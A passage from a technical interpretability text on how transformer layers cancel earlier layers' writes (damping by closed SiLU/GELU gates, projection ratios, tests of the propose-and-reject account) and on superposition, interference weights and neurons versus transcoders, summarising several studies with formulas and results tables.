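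Both measurements are useful. The raw values determine the divisor and include the outliers' effects, while the corrected values describe how layers treat the other directions, where most token-specific information is likely to be. It is best to report both, and to look at the omitted tokens and coordinates separately before deleting a component that writes to them.

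## Checking whether later layers cancel earlier ones

A write stays in the residual stream unless a later component writes in the opposite direction. Massive activations are an extreme case of this cancellation, because a few late layers remove what a few early layers added. Milder cancellation happens throughout many trained models, and wherever it does, the size of a write overstates how much of it reaches the output.

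### A head whose output later heads erase

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a case of erasure in GELU-4L, a small four-layer language model. In erasure, a component writes a vector, later components use it, and then another component reads the vector and writes a negative version of it.

To measure this, they use the projection ratio,

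$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2},$$

which gives the amount of $b$ present in $a$. If $b$ is a head's output and $a$ is the stream at some later point, a ratio of 1 means that the output is fully present and 0 means that it is gone. If $a$ is a later component's output, a ratio of −0.3 means that this component removes 30% of $b$.

On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for the output of head 2 in layer 0 stayed at about 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 each cancelled part of this output, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of it.

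The six heads might have cancelled the early head's output by coincidence. To rule this out, the researchers subtracted that output from the input the six heads use to compute their value vectors, leaving the attention weights unchanged. The ratio after layer 2 was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the erasure depends on the early head's output being part of that input.

Suppose an early head adds 4 to a logit, and a later head reads this output and subtracts 3.6. Direct logit attribution gives the early head +4 and the later head −3.6, and a magnitude score ranks both highly. But removing the early head lowers the logit by only 0.4, because the later head then has nothing to erase.

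Janiak and colleagues measured an early head's direct effect on the difference between the top two logits in GELU-4L. They compared it with the part of six later heads' effect that depended on the early head's output. The correlation was −0.70, and on average the later heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent effect.

They also wrote four prompts on which direct logit attribution gives the early head a large effect that it doesn't have. One is a sentence about a cupboard that should end in "bottom" rather than "top". According to the attribution, the head raises the logit of "bottom" relative to "top", but this value barely changed when they fed the head unrelated text. The same change strongly affected the values for four other heads. A head that adds a nearly constant vector could produce this result without any erasure, so the correlation is better evidence of erasure.

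Removing the early head may change the prediction even if later layers erase its output, because layer 1 could read that output while it was in the stream. Janiak and colleagues recommend pairing direct logit attribution with activation patching, and Oskin adopts this procedure. Janiak and colleagues' evidence comes from one head in one small model, so it shows that near-complete erasure can happen but not how common it is.

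### How write size changes with depth

The length of the stream also affects how much a write matters. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems and found that the stream grew rapidly with depth, while the layers' outputs grew more slowly. Because every layer reads a normalized copy of the stream, a write of a given length changes the input of later layers less when the stream is longer. A write of length 5 perpendicular to the stream turns a stream of length 10 by 27 degrees and one of length 100 by 3 degrees.

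Csordás and colleagues therefore divided each layer's output norm by the norm of the stream it was added to. This ratio was steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The drop was weaker in the Qwen3 models, and in Qwen3 32B the early layers contributed less than the late ones.

To see whether relative size measures importance, they skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the outputs of later layers much less than skipping one in the first half, and it barely affected predictions for later tokens. But it changed the prediction at the current token about as much. **A small relative write therefore suggests little influence on later layers, but the layer may still matter to the next token.**

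Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between what each layer adds to the residual stream and the stream before that addition. After the first few layers, it was mostly negative until the middle of the model, where it abruptly became positive. They interpret negative values as erasing features and positive values as strengthening them. They warn that superposition may complicate this interpretation, and that the cosine doesn't detect new features written at the same time.

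The cosine is also a poor measure of the amount erased. If the stream is (10, 0), a layer that writes (−1, 0) has a cosine of −1 with it, and a layer that writes (−1, 3) has a cosine of −0.32. Both layers remove a tenth of the stream, so both have a projection ratio of −0.1.

How strongly layers oppose the stream can vary with the task. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) applied the same two measures to problems that need different numbers of reasoning steps. In nearly all the Pythia models, the cosine between writes and the stream was markedly lower on problems with more steps. An analyst should therefore measure cancellation on the kind of text the importance score is meant for.

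### Cancellation between adjacent layers

A write can oppose the whole stream without opposing any particular layer. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared layers directly by averaging the cosine between the writes of every pair of layers over about 100,000 tokens of WikiText. A layer's write here includes both its attention and its MLP output.

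In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the writes of adjacent layers partly opposed each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2. This opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model. Writes from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed the same way. GPT-2 and the Phi models showed no consistent opposition.

A cosine of −0.2 is unlikely to arise by chance. Cosines between random directions in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream have a standard deviation of 1/64, or 0.016. Real writes cluster in fewer dimensions, which makes large cosines more likely by chance, so Patrawala and colleagues also paired writes from different tokens. Those pairs had a mean cosine of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, which puts even −0.1 about three standard deviations below the mean.

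However, the effect on a sum is modest. Two writes of equal length with a cosine of −0.2 have a cancellation ratio of 0.63, compared with 0.71 for two unrelated writes. The second layer removes a fifth of what the first wrote, much less than the near-complete erasure in GELU-4L.

Training produces this opposition. In OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through pretraining, had begun to appear by 21%, and then strengthened. The opposition also varies by token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the number of adjacent pairs with a cosine below −0.1 averaged 12.4 on newline tokens and 7.6 on "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation generally had more such pairs than ordinary words. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend more on context.

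The opposition between layers persists in Gemma 2, which normalizes each layer's output as well as its input, and in OLMo 2, which normalizes only the outputs. This counts against the explanation that normalizing a layer's input removes information about the residual stream's norm, so the layer may write too much and the next layer then corrects it.

#### The causal and Jacobian tests

To test whether the next layer responds to the previous write, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the write in the next layer's input from zero to double its normal strength. The cosine between the two layers' writes fell almost linearly as the strength increased. With the write removed, the cosine became positive. The next layer therefore opposes the write because the write is in its input.

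They then asked whether the layer opposes every part of the write equally. The Jacobian $J$ of a layer is the matrix of derivatives that maps a small change in the layer's input to the resulting change in its output. Its symmetric part, $(J + J^\top)/2$, has perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue gives the layer's response along one of them. An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer removes a small push completely, 0 means it leaves the push unchanged, and +0.5 means it adds half as much again.

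Patrawala and colleagues examined pairs of layers in which the later layer cancelled the earlier one, taking the 50 eigenvectors that contained the largest share of what the earlier layer wrote. The eigenvalues of these eigenvectors clustered near −1 and near +0.5, whereas in pairs without cancellation the eigenvalues clustered near zero. The researchers conclude that layers correct some directions and reinforce others.

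They interpret this as "propose and reject", in which one layer proposes several candidate features and the next uses context to remove the wrong ones. For example, at the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might propose "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. They say they didn't test this interpretation.

If later layers erase part of a write to correct errors, a score that counts the erased part is misleading. But erasure is weak evidence about which content matters if the next layer weakens almost everything.

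### Attention, co-writing and damping

Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested the interpretation by splitting the next layer's response into three parts. Let $v$ be the write of layer $j-1$ and $\hat v$ its direction. Let $a_j$ be the attention output of layer $j$, and $m_j(x)$ the output of its MLP for input $x$. In units of the length of $v$, the three parts are

$$A = \frac{\hat v \cdot a_j}{\|v\|}, \qquad C = \frac{\hat v \cdot m_j(x - v)}{\|v\|}, \qquad D = \frac{\hat v \cdot \big(m_j(x - v) - m_j(x)\big)}{\|v\|}.$$

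$A$ is what attention writes along $v$. $C$, the co-writing, is what the MLP would write along $v$ if $v$ were missing from its input. $D$, the damping, is how much less the MLP writes along $v$ because $v$ is present. The layer's total output along $v$ is $A + C - D$, so it cancels part of the previous write only if $D$ exceeds $A + C$.

This also gives a simpler explanation for the positive cosine that Patrawala and colleagues found after removing the write. Without the write there is no damping, which leaves only what the layer would have written anyway.

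In OLMo 1B, co-writing stayed between 0.12 and 0.18 throughout training, while damping grew from 0.004 to 0.304. The cosine between adjacent layers turned negative when damping overtook the other terms. A model can therefore damp writes substantially without the cosine turning negative, and a cosine near zero doesn't mean that the next layer was unaffected by the write.

### How a closed gate writes against its input

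Most of this damping comes from closed gates, for which SiLU and GELU return small negative values. Suppose that a small push $r$ changes the normalized input from $z$ to $z + r$. The write of a gated neuron then changes by approximately

$$\big[\phi(g_k \cdot z)\,(u_k \cdot r) + \phi'(g_k \cdot z)\,(g_k \cdot r)\,(u_k \cdot z)\big]\, d_k.$$

The first term passes through the up projection and the second through the gate. If the push does not change the gate input, only the first term matters. Let the up vector be (1, 0) and the push (0.1, 0), and consider a SiLU neuron:

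| Output vector | Gate input −1 (gate value −0.27) | Gate input 2 (gate value 1.76) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0), along the up vector | Removes 13% of the push | Adds 88% of the push |
| (−0.5, 0), against the up vector | Adds 13% of the push | Removes 88% of the push |

With SiLU, a neuron whose output vector points along its up vector strengthens the signal it reads when its gate is open and weakens that signal when its gate is closed. With ReLU, the neuron would have no effect when its gate is closed.

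One closed neuron has a small effect, but many are closed at once. In the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied, 62% to 83% of gates were closed at a typical token. In the layers they measured, 53% to 91% of neurons had output vectors that pointed along their up vectors.

These small effects add up even along a direction with no meaning. If $r$ is a random unit vector in $n$ dimensions, the average of $(u_k \cdot r)(d_k \cdot r)$ is $(u_k \cdot d_k)/n$, which is positive for every neuron of this kind and becomes negative when multiplied by a negative gate value. Each such neuron therefore slightly reduces a random perturbation on average, so the layer weakens its input without detecting what the input represents.

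Closed neurons of this kind accounted for 71% to 140% of the damping of the previous write. The share can exceed 100% because open neurons with the same kind of weights have the opposite effect. GPT-2 and Pythia 160M have no gates, and their damping comes from active neurons whose output vectors point against the vectors they read.

### Does the next layer respond to what the write contains?

If the next layer cancels particular content, it should damp a meaningful write much more than a meaningless vector of the same length. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this by replacing the previous layer's write with other vectors at 12 positions in each of 32 documents and rerunning the whole next layer. They matched each replacement to the original write in length and in its component along the stream. They then calculated how much cancellation would remain if the layer damped the real write only as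 much as the replacement.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the next layer would add +0.257 along the direction of the previous layer's write if that write were absent. When the write is present, the next layer adds 0.502 less, for a total of −0.245. The layer damps a random direction by 0.429, and that much damping would give a total of −0.172, or 70% of the actual cancellation.

The last two columns of the table give the share of the cancellation that would remain for a random direction and for a random vector with the same statistics as the previous layer's writes. The other columns give everything the layer writes, including the attention output.

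| Model | Output along the write if it is absent | Damping | Total | Random direction | Previous layer's statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.257 | 0.502 | −0.245 | 70% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.204 | 0.393 | −0.189 | 57% | 95% |
| OLMo 1B | 0.183 | 0.355 | −0.172 | 59% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | 0.218 | 0.364 | −0.146 | 55% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.152 | 0.289 | −0.137 | 69% | 102% |
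| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 0.156 | 0.287 | −0.131 | 59% | 91% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.126 | 0.169 | −0.043 | 40% | 143% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.128 | 0.168 | −0.040 | 47% | 136% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.162 | 0.201 | −0.039 | 50% | 155% |

In the six models where later layers clearly cancel earlier ones, 55% to 70% of the cancellation would remain if the previous layer's write were replaced with a random direction. Another 26% to 41% comes from extra damping of the directions that the previous layer tends to use. At most 12% is specific to what that layer wrote at a given token. Replacing its write with one from an unrelated document would keep 87% to 99% of the cancellation.

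#### Results that count against this account

Before running the test, Dam and Gopalakrishnan set criteria that would refute their claim that the cancellation is mostly not specific to the write. The weakly cancelling models met one of these criteria. In each of the three that showed any cancellation, less than half of it would remain if a random direction replaced the write. Mistral's share is just under 50% before rounding, and the uncertainty intervals for Mistral and Phi-3-mini include one half. The results from an earlier version of the test had not met the criterion. The researchers corrected how the test matched the replacements to the write, and adopted the new version after seeing its results.

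Part of the reason is arithmetic. Mistral damps the real write 1.11 times as much as a random direction, a smaller ratio than in any of the six clear cases. But its damping barely exceeds what the layer writes anyway, so a small difference in damping removes half of the total. All three models also damped vectors with the previous layer's statistics more than they damped the real write, which is hard to explain if the damping targets specific content.

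The result also depends on how researchers measure the writes. The figures in the table leave out outlier dimensions and each layer's average write, whereas Patrawala and colleagues used raw activations. Using raw activations changes the share for a random direction by at most 0.10 in every clear case except Gemma 2B. The share for the previous layer's statistics breaks down in both Gemma 2B and OLMo 1B. Under a rule Dam and Gopalakrishnan set in advance, the split depends on the measurement in three of the six models.

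#### Harmful and helpful parts of a write

A layer could damp whole writes at similar rates and still damp the harmful parts of each write more than the rest. To test for this, Dam and Gopalakrishnan split the previous MLP's write into the contributions of its neurons. They used a gradient estimate to label each contribution harmful if adding it would raise the model's loss and helpful if adding it would lower the loss. Replacing the most harmful 2% of contributions with their averages lowered the loss, and replacing the most helpful 2% raised it, as expected if the labels were correct.

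In seven models, the next MLP damped harmful contributions about as much as helpful ones (0.98 to 1.02 times as much), so the test found no sign that it selectively rejects harmful ones. The test was sensitive enough to detect an artificial rejector added to each model, which removed a quarter of the stream's component along each of the 64 most harmful contributions. Measured against this rejector, any real rejection could remove at most 6.4% of a harmful contribution in OLMo 1B and 0.6% in the other six models.

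When the eigenvalue analysis was repeated on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 37% of the relevant eigenvalues for the previous write were below −0.75 and 29% were above +0.25. For the same layer's write at a different token, the figures were 41% and 16%. Because the two clusters appear even for a write that doesn't belong to the context, they are weak evidence that the layer selects by content.

Later layers may still cancel some features selectively. In three models, the next MLP damped output directions 4% to 14% more for tokens that don't fit the context than for tokens that do. The harmful and helpful labels also reflect only the immediate effect on the loss, and a layer might reject features by another standard. Still, the planted rejector makes it hard to argue that propose-and-reject explains most of the cancellation in the models that show it clearly.

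### Removing the closed side of the gate

If closed gates cause the cancellation, setting their negative values to zero should remove it. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tried this in trained models and in models trained from scratch. They also examined a public pair of models with different activation functions. The table gives the cosine between adjacent layers' writes, after the corrections for outlier dimensions and average writes.

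| Comparison | With negative gate values | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| One MLP at a time, Qwen2.5 0.5B | −0.184 | −0.029 |
| One MLP at a time, Llama 3.2 1B | −0.222 | +0.032 |
| Continued pretraining, Qwen2.5 0.5B | −0.170 | +0.021 |
| Continued pretraining, Llama 3.2 1B | −0.181 | +0.148 |
| Small models trained from scratch | −0.031 to −0.026 | −0.022 in one run, +0.027 to +0.038 in three |
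| Public 1.3B models, SwiGLU and ReGLU | +0.047 | +0.021 |

The researchers tested one MLP at a time and held the layer's input fixed, so this result nearly restates the finding that closed neurons account for the damping. Co-writing also fell, from 0.208 to 0.023 in Qwen. As a control, they randomly dropped open gate values, which made the cancellation stronger. Under their preset rule, the original effect counted as "not specific" because the control also changed the cosine, although in the opposite direction.

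Continued pretraining is more informative because the other neurons could have restored the damping during training. The researchers trained each model on another 249 million tokens while gradually scaling its negative gate values to zero and then holding them there. In Qwen, the damping ended at −0.002, compared with 0.320 after ordinary continued pretraining.

The change also made the models worse, by 0.165 nats per token in Qwen and 0.341 in Llama, and this general damage might have removed the cancellation. Two control versions of Qwen lost about as much performance but kept their negative gate values. One randomly dropped positive gate values and the other capped them. Later layers still cancelled earlier ones in both controls, with cosines of −0.175 and −0.218, so the lost performance doesn't explain the result in Qwen. The equivalent Llama control didn't match the performance loss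 closely enough to rule out that explanation.

Small models trained from scratch give weaker support. Those with negative gate values cancelled only slightly, and so did one of the four without them. The comparison was at equal loss, which the models without negative gate values needed about 50% more training tokens to reach. Those models still had about a fifth of the average damping, and this remaining damping came from open neurons whose output vectors point against their up vectors. The negative cosines also appear only after subtracting each layer's average write.

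The public pair shows the opposite pattern. ReGLU uses ReLU for the gate, so it has no negative gate values, yet its cosine was closer to negative than SwiGLU's. Later layers don't cancel earlier ones in either model, so the pair can't show what causes cancellation in models where it occurs. It does show that an analyst can't predict the amount of cancellation from the activation function alone.

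### Neurons that oppose what activates them

The weights of trained models give related evidence. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) compared each neuron's output vector with its effective read vector. The read vector is the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the residual stream, averaged over many inputs. If the dot product of these vectors is negative, the neuron tends to write against the direction that activates it. The sum of these dot products over a layer is the trace of the layer's average Jacobian. Dividing the trace by the number of dimensions gives the layer's average response to a random push, so a negative sum means the layer damps random pushes on average.

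In 405-million-parameter GELU models, 83.2% of neurons had a negative dot product, compared with half before training. Among the 16 neurons in each layer with the largest absolute dot products, the share was 98.5%. In five GPT-2 small models trained from different random starting points, the sign typically settled in a layer's strongest neurons after about 200 steps, when the dot products had reached only 1% of their final size. The pattern did not form in models trained on text with the tokens in random order.

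Damping also occurs in models without gating. The GPT-2 family has many neurons that oppose their own inputs, but it shows no cancellation between adjacent layers, perhaps because its damping doesn't exceed what the layers write anyway.

For gated models, Oh and colleagues show that the weights alone can give the wrong sign for a neuron's effect. The dot product of the up and output vectors ignores the gate, and a gate that is usually closed reverses the effect. In the first quarter of OLMo 1B's layers, the sign from the weights matched the sign from the effective read vector for 80% of neurons early in training and 17% at the end. Over the same period, the share of neurons with a negative average gate value rose from 18% to 84%. Anyone classifying gated neurons by their weights should therefore also record how often each gate is open.

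Closed gates explain only part of the opposition in OLMo 1B. When Oh and colleagues set the negative gate values to zero without retraining, most neurons in the middle layers still opposed their inputs. Dam and Gopalakrishnan calculate that the share of opposing neurons in the layers they studied falls from 97% to 63%.

Oh and colleagues also measured how long a neuron's write to the residual stream lasts. Four layers later, the write's effect on the neurons that read it was about three fifths of what it would have been if the stream had not changed, and twelve layers later it was about a fifth. The size of an early neuron's write is therefore a poor guide to how much of it later layers receive.

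### Ranking by write size

General damping should do little harm to a ranking by size within one layer, as long as later layers weaken every write at a similar rate. They damp harmful and helpful contributions similarly, which supports this assumption. The assumption fails for components like the GELU-4L head, whose output a specific group of later heads removes.

Size is a less reliable guide when comparing writes **between layers**. Later layers can weaken what an early layer writes, but no layer comes after the last one to weaken its writes. Late layers also tend to write longer vectors, and the residual stream they add to is longer too. Dividing a write's length by the stream's length corrects for this growth, but it doesn't show whether later layers erase the write, and it can understate a late layer's effect on the current token.

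A feature with a large value in one layer's output may not persist through later layers. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be why many features extracted from one layer seem unrelated to the text that activates them. Their suggestion relies on propose-and-reject, but the later tests make that less likely to be the main cause of cancellation.

Deleting a component just because it undoes earlier work would also be a mistake, since the model depends on the erasure. In seven models, Dam and Gopalakrishnan added back the part of the previous write that an MLP had erased. This raised the loss 1.3 to 3.5 times as much as adding an equally long vector along another document's write. The erased content may have been wrong, or later layers may have learned to work without it.

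### How to compute the check

The most direct measure of erasure is the share of a write that survives. If a component writes $w$ and the later components up to some layer $l$ write $c_1, c_2, \dots$, the surviving share is

$$p_l = 1 + \sum_k \frac{c_k \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}.$$

The fraction of a write that survives is the projection ratio of the stream onto that write, excluding anything the stream contained before it. If three later components have ratios of −0.3, −0.2 and +0.1, the fraction is 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, so 60% of the write survives. It helps to report the negative and positive terms separately, because one later component may restore what another erased.

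An analyst can compute $p_l$ from one ordinary run of the model per text:

1. Record every write at a few hundred positions across several dozen documents. Leave out the first token, and compute the results both with and without the corrections for outlier dimensions and average writes.
2. Calculate $p_l$ after each later layer, not just the next one. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that an MLP damps a write from two layers back almost as much as one from the previous layer, even though the cosine between layers two apart is close to zero.
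3. Repeat the calculation with $w$ taken from a different document. If the later components oppose it equally, they are writing in a fixed direction and not responding to this write.

If much of the write disappears, removing $w$ from the input of one later layer and rerunning that layer separates the layer's damping of $w$ from what it would write without $w$. Inserting a random vector of the same length then shows how much of the damping is general rather than specific to $w$. The random vector should have the same component along the stream as $w$, because normalization hides small changes in that direction.

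For a signed score, the analyst can combine the write with the erasure it causes. If $a_t(w)$ is the write's direct logit attribution and $e$ is a later component's output, which becomes $e'$ when $w$ is missing from its input, the combined effect is

$$a_t(w) + \sum_e \big(a_t(e) - a_t(e')\big).$$

In the earlier example, this gives 4 + (−3.6 − 0) = 0.4, which matches the effect of removing the early head. The sum should include components that strengthen the write as well as those that erase it. If it includes only each component's direct response, it omits effects that pass through several components in turn, so it is best used for choosing which components to ablate.

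## Checking for superposition

Even if no later layer erases a write, its size can be hard to interpret because the write may represent several things at once. In interpretability research, a "feature" is a property that a network represents as a direction, such as "this text is French". In superposition these directions overlap, so reading one feature also picks up parts of others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream and an output direction for each of more than 128,000 tokens.

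### Interference between two features

Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be unit vectors with a cosine of −0.5, and suppose both features are active with a strength of 1, so the stream is $f_1 + f_2$. Taking the dot product with $f_1$ to read the first feature gives

$$f_1 \cdot (f_1 + f_2) = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5,$$

and reading the second feature also gives 0.5. The sum has length $\sqrt{1 + 1 - 1} = 1$, compared with a total size of 2, so the cancellation ratio is 0.5. Both features look half as strong as they are.

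With more features, the reading of feature $i$ is its own strength plus interference from the others:

$$a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(f_i \cdot f_j).$$

The interference is usually small because few features are active at once. Interference can also have the opposite sign. If the cosine were +0.5, both readings would be 1.5. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that networks can arrange correlated features so that interference reinforces the reading, particularly when the network has few dimensions and its training penalizes large weights.

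A neuron's pre-activation mixes features in the same way. Suppose its read vector has dot products of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.9 with three feature directions. A pre-activation of 1.4 could mean that the first two features are both active at 1, or that the first is active alone at 1.75. If the first is active at 9 and the third at 8, the pre-activation is 7.2 − 7.2 = 0, although both features are strong.

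### Why better features leave misleading connections

Replacing neurons with learned features could fix the mixing, but the connections between features would still pass through the same crowded stream. The virtual weight between two features is the dot product of the first feature's output vector and the second's input vector. In a stream with 256 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/16. If a feature's output vector is compared with the input vectors of 4,096 unrelated features, the largest cosine will usually exceed 0.2 by chance.

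Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study these accidental connections in small networks in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. In one experiment, they trained networks to approximate a known function of 128 features using only 16 dimensions. Useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones couldn't separate them. When they trained a simpler network twice from different random starting points, only the useful weights agreed between runs. They describe these results as very preliminary.

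*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests a learned ranking on the same kind of toy model. Removing the lowest-ranked weights reduced the loss below the intact model's, so some interference weights were increasing the loss.

### Measuring interference in a trained transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same problem in a transformer trained on English text and code. The model has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 1,024 ReLU neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalization, so every path between two components is a fixed product of matrices.

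The researchers wanted units that are easier to interpret than neurons, so they trained a transcoder, a wider network that predicts the MLP's output from its input using a few active features at a time. They then multiplied the weights along every path between tokens, positions, features and logits, which gave six families of virtual weights.

| Family | What each weight connects |
|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | The current token or position to an output logit |
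| Tokens→Features | The current token or position to a transcoder feature |
| Features→Logits | A transcoder feature to an output logit |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | A token or position that a head attends to, to an output logit |
| Tokens→OV→Features | A token or position that a head attends to, to a transcoder feature |
| QK | A pair of tokens or positions to a head's attention score |

With a correction for the transcoder's errors, these weights reproduce the original model exactly. But all 331 million of them are computed from only 2.9 million parameters, so training could not have set each one independently.

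#### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two ways. **Effectiveness** measures how much a weight changes the output probabilities, whether or not the change is an improvement. It is an estimate of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight. The estimate uses the Fisher information matrix, which describes how the softmax responds to small changes in the logits. For a weight $w$ into the logit of token $j$, it is

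$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1 - p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the source's activation and $p_j$ is the token's probability. With $s = 1$, a weight of 3 into a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores 0.00045. A weight of 0.5 into a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.026, nearly 60 times as much.

**Helpfulness** is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so harmful weights score below zero. If $t$ is the token that actually comes next, the helpfulness of a weight into a logit is

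$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\big].$$

If $s = 1$, $w = 3$ and $p_j = 0.001$, removing the weight raises the loss by 3.0 when token $j$ comes next and lowers it by 0.00095 when another token does. The weight therefore helps on average only if token $j$ comes next more often than about once in 3,200 times.

#### Large weights that do harm

In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model should predict "E" after "IN". The largest Tokens→Logits weight from "IN" raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so any effect the weight has is harmful. Other paths lower the logit of "utions" so much that this weight is only about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moves "utions" down the list and puts "E" second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

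A second example is a transcoder feature that is active mainly on newlines in blocks of code, although its largest positive input weights come from token positions. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel. A plot of one against the other has a slope of −0.993 and an $r^2$ of 0.912. Their sum is roughly constant and never exceeds about 30% of what the feature needs to activate.

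Position therefore barely affects this feature, even though the position weights are large. The feature's main input comes through attention from code tokens such as "public". Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this input, but the other whitespace tokens also have negative direct weights that keep the feature off. The newline's direct weight is small and positive, so it ranks low in a list sorted by size, although it is among the most effective weights.

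Sorting weights by size works for some features. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead hardly changes the list. Results are mixed for a feature for French and other European word endings. Its largest weights are to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves these down the list but leaves some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

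#### Pruning by effectiveness

Removing the least effective 70% of all the virtual weights raised the loss on new text by about 0.01 nats per token, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Ranking the weights by size instead did much worse at every level of pruning. Within individual families, ranking by size also did worse, except among the negative Features→Logits weights.

Turner and colleagues also estimated the helpfulness of 1,111 weights, chosen to cover the full range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, some of those in the middle were helpful and others harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times as high as any harmful one. Weight size showed the same gap in only some families.

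Even so, the pruned model is still complex. Keeping 30% of the virtual weights leaves about 99 million, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, but keeping only 2.4% of the weights would preserve an estimated 90% of the total helpfulness. This estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so it may not hold when many are removed together.

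The model's simplicity limits how far these results apply. It has only one layer, so no later layer can erase or amplify a write, and it has no normalization, so a virtual weight has the same direct effect on every input. Turner and colleagues say that their measures would take too much compute for all six families in a frontier model. The transcoder also has some features that respond to several unrelated things. These features can't explain the "utions" weight, because it connects a token directly to a logit, bypassing the transcoder.

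### Neurons, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

An analyst who wants to rank parts of an MLP layer can rank the model's own neurons or the features of a separately trained network. One such network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), is trained to reconstruct the model's internal state from a few active features. Another, a transcoder, is trained to reproduce the computation of a whole MLP layer.

SAE and transcoder features normally have non-negative activations, but their effects can still be positive or negative. As with ReLU neurons, two features with the same activation can push a token's logit in opposite directions.

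Researchers usually choose learned features because they expect neurons to mix too many concepts. Arora and colleagues argue that some earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector instead of the neurons' activations. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes neurons more natural units than output coordinates. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons with integrated gradients, but the difference disappeared with Arora and colleagues' one-pass method.

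Another of their experiments shows that neurons in gated layers need signed scores. They traced how an instruction-tuned version of the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, and selected 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions. Of these, 13 contribute through negative activations, including neuron 8079 in layer 23, which is associated with naming a capital. In most of 50 similar questions, rescaling this neuron's activation alone could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. A score that counted only positive activations would miss it. The circuits leave out neurons that oppose the answer, because Arora and colleagues kept only neurons whose signed attribution was above a positive threshold.

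#### Transcoder features that match neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, find that in late layers the choice between neurons and transcoders matters less than it seems. They split each gated neuron into two units, one for positive activations and one for negative. The two units have opposite output vectors, and at high activations each responds mainly to one direction, the up vector plus or minus the gate vector. They then looked for transcoder features whose read and output vectors both had high cosine similarity with those of one of these units.

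They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The table shows their results for one series of Gemma transcoders, measured two-thirds of the way through each model with a similarity threshold of 0.6.

| Model | Share of transcoder features that match a neuron | Share of feature activations from those features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
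| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The matching features also account for most of the transcoder's resemblance to the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for the matching features alone, and about 0.05 for the remaining features.

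Most of the other features also depend on the random starting point. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each, only 22,000 features appeared in both. The layer has 20,480 neuron halves, counting each neuron once per sign. An importance ranking of transcoder features may therefore include many that retraining would not reproduce.

Transcoders represent some specific concepts better than neurons do. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the example that activated the best transcoder feature most strongly contained the right phrase, which almost never happened with neurons. In a prompt about translating the Russian word for "red", the model used three neurons that also respond to unrelated things, while the transcoder combined neurons into features more specific to "red".

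A neuron's very large activations may be less ambiguous than its moderate ones. In an automated test on Gemma 3 4B, the strongest activations of neurons were about as consistent in meaning as those of transcoder features, but neurons did noticeably worse when the test included weaker activations.

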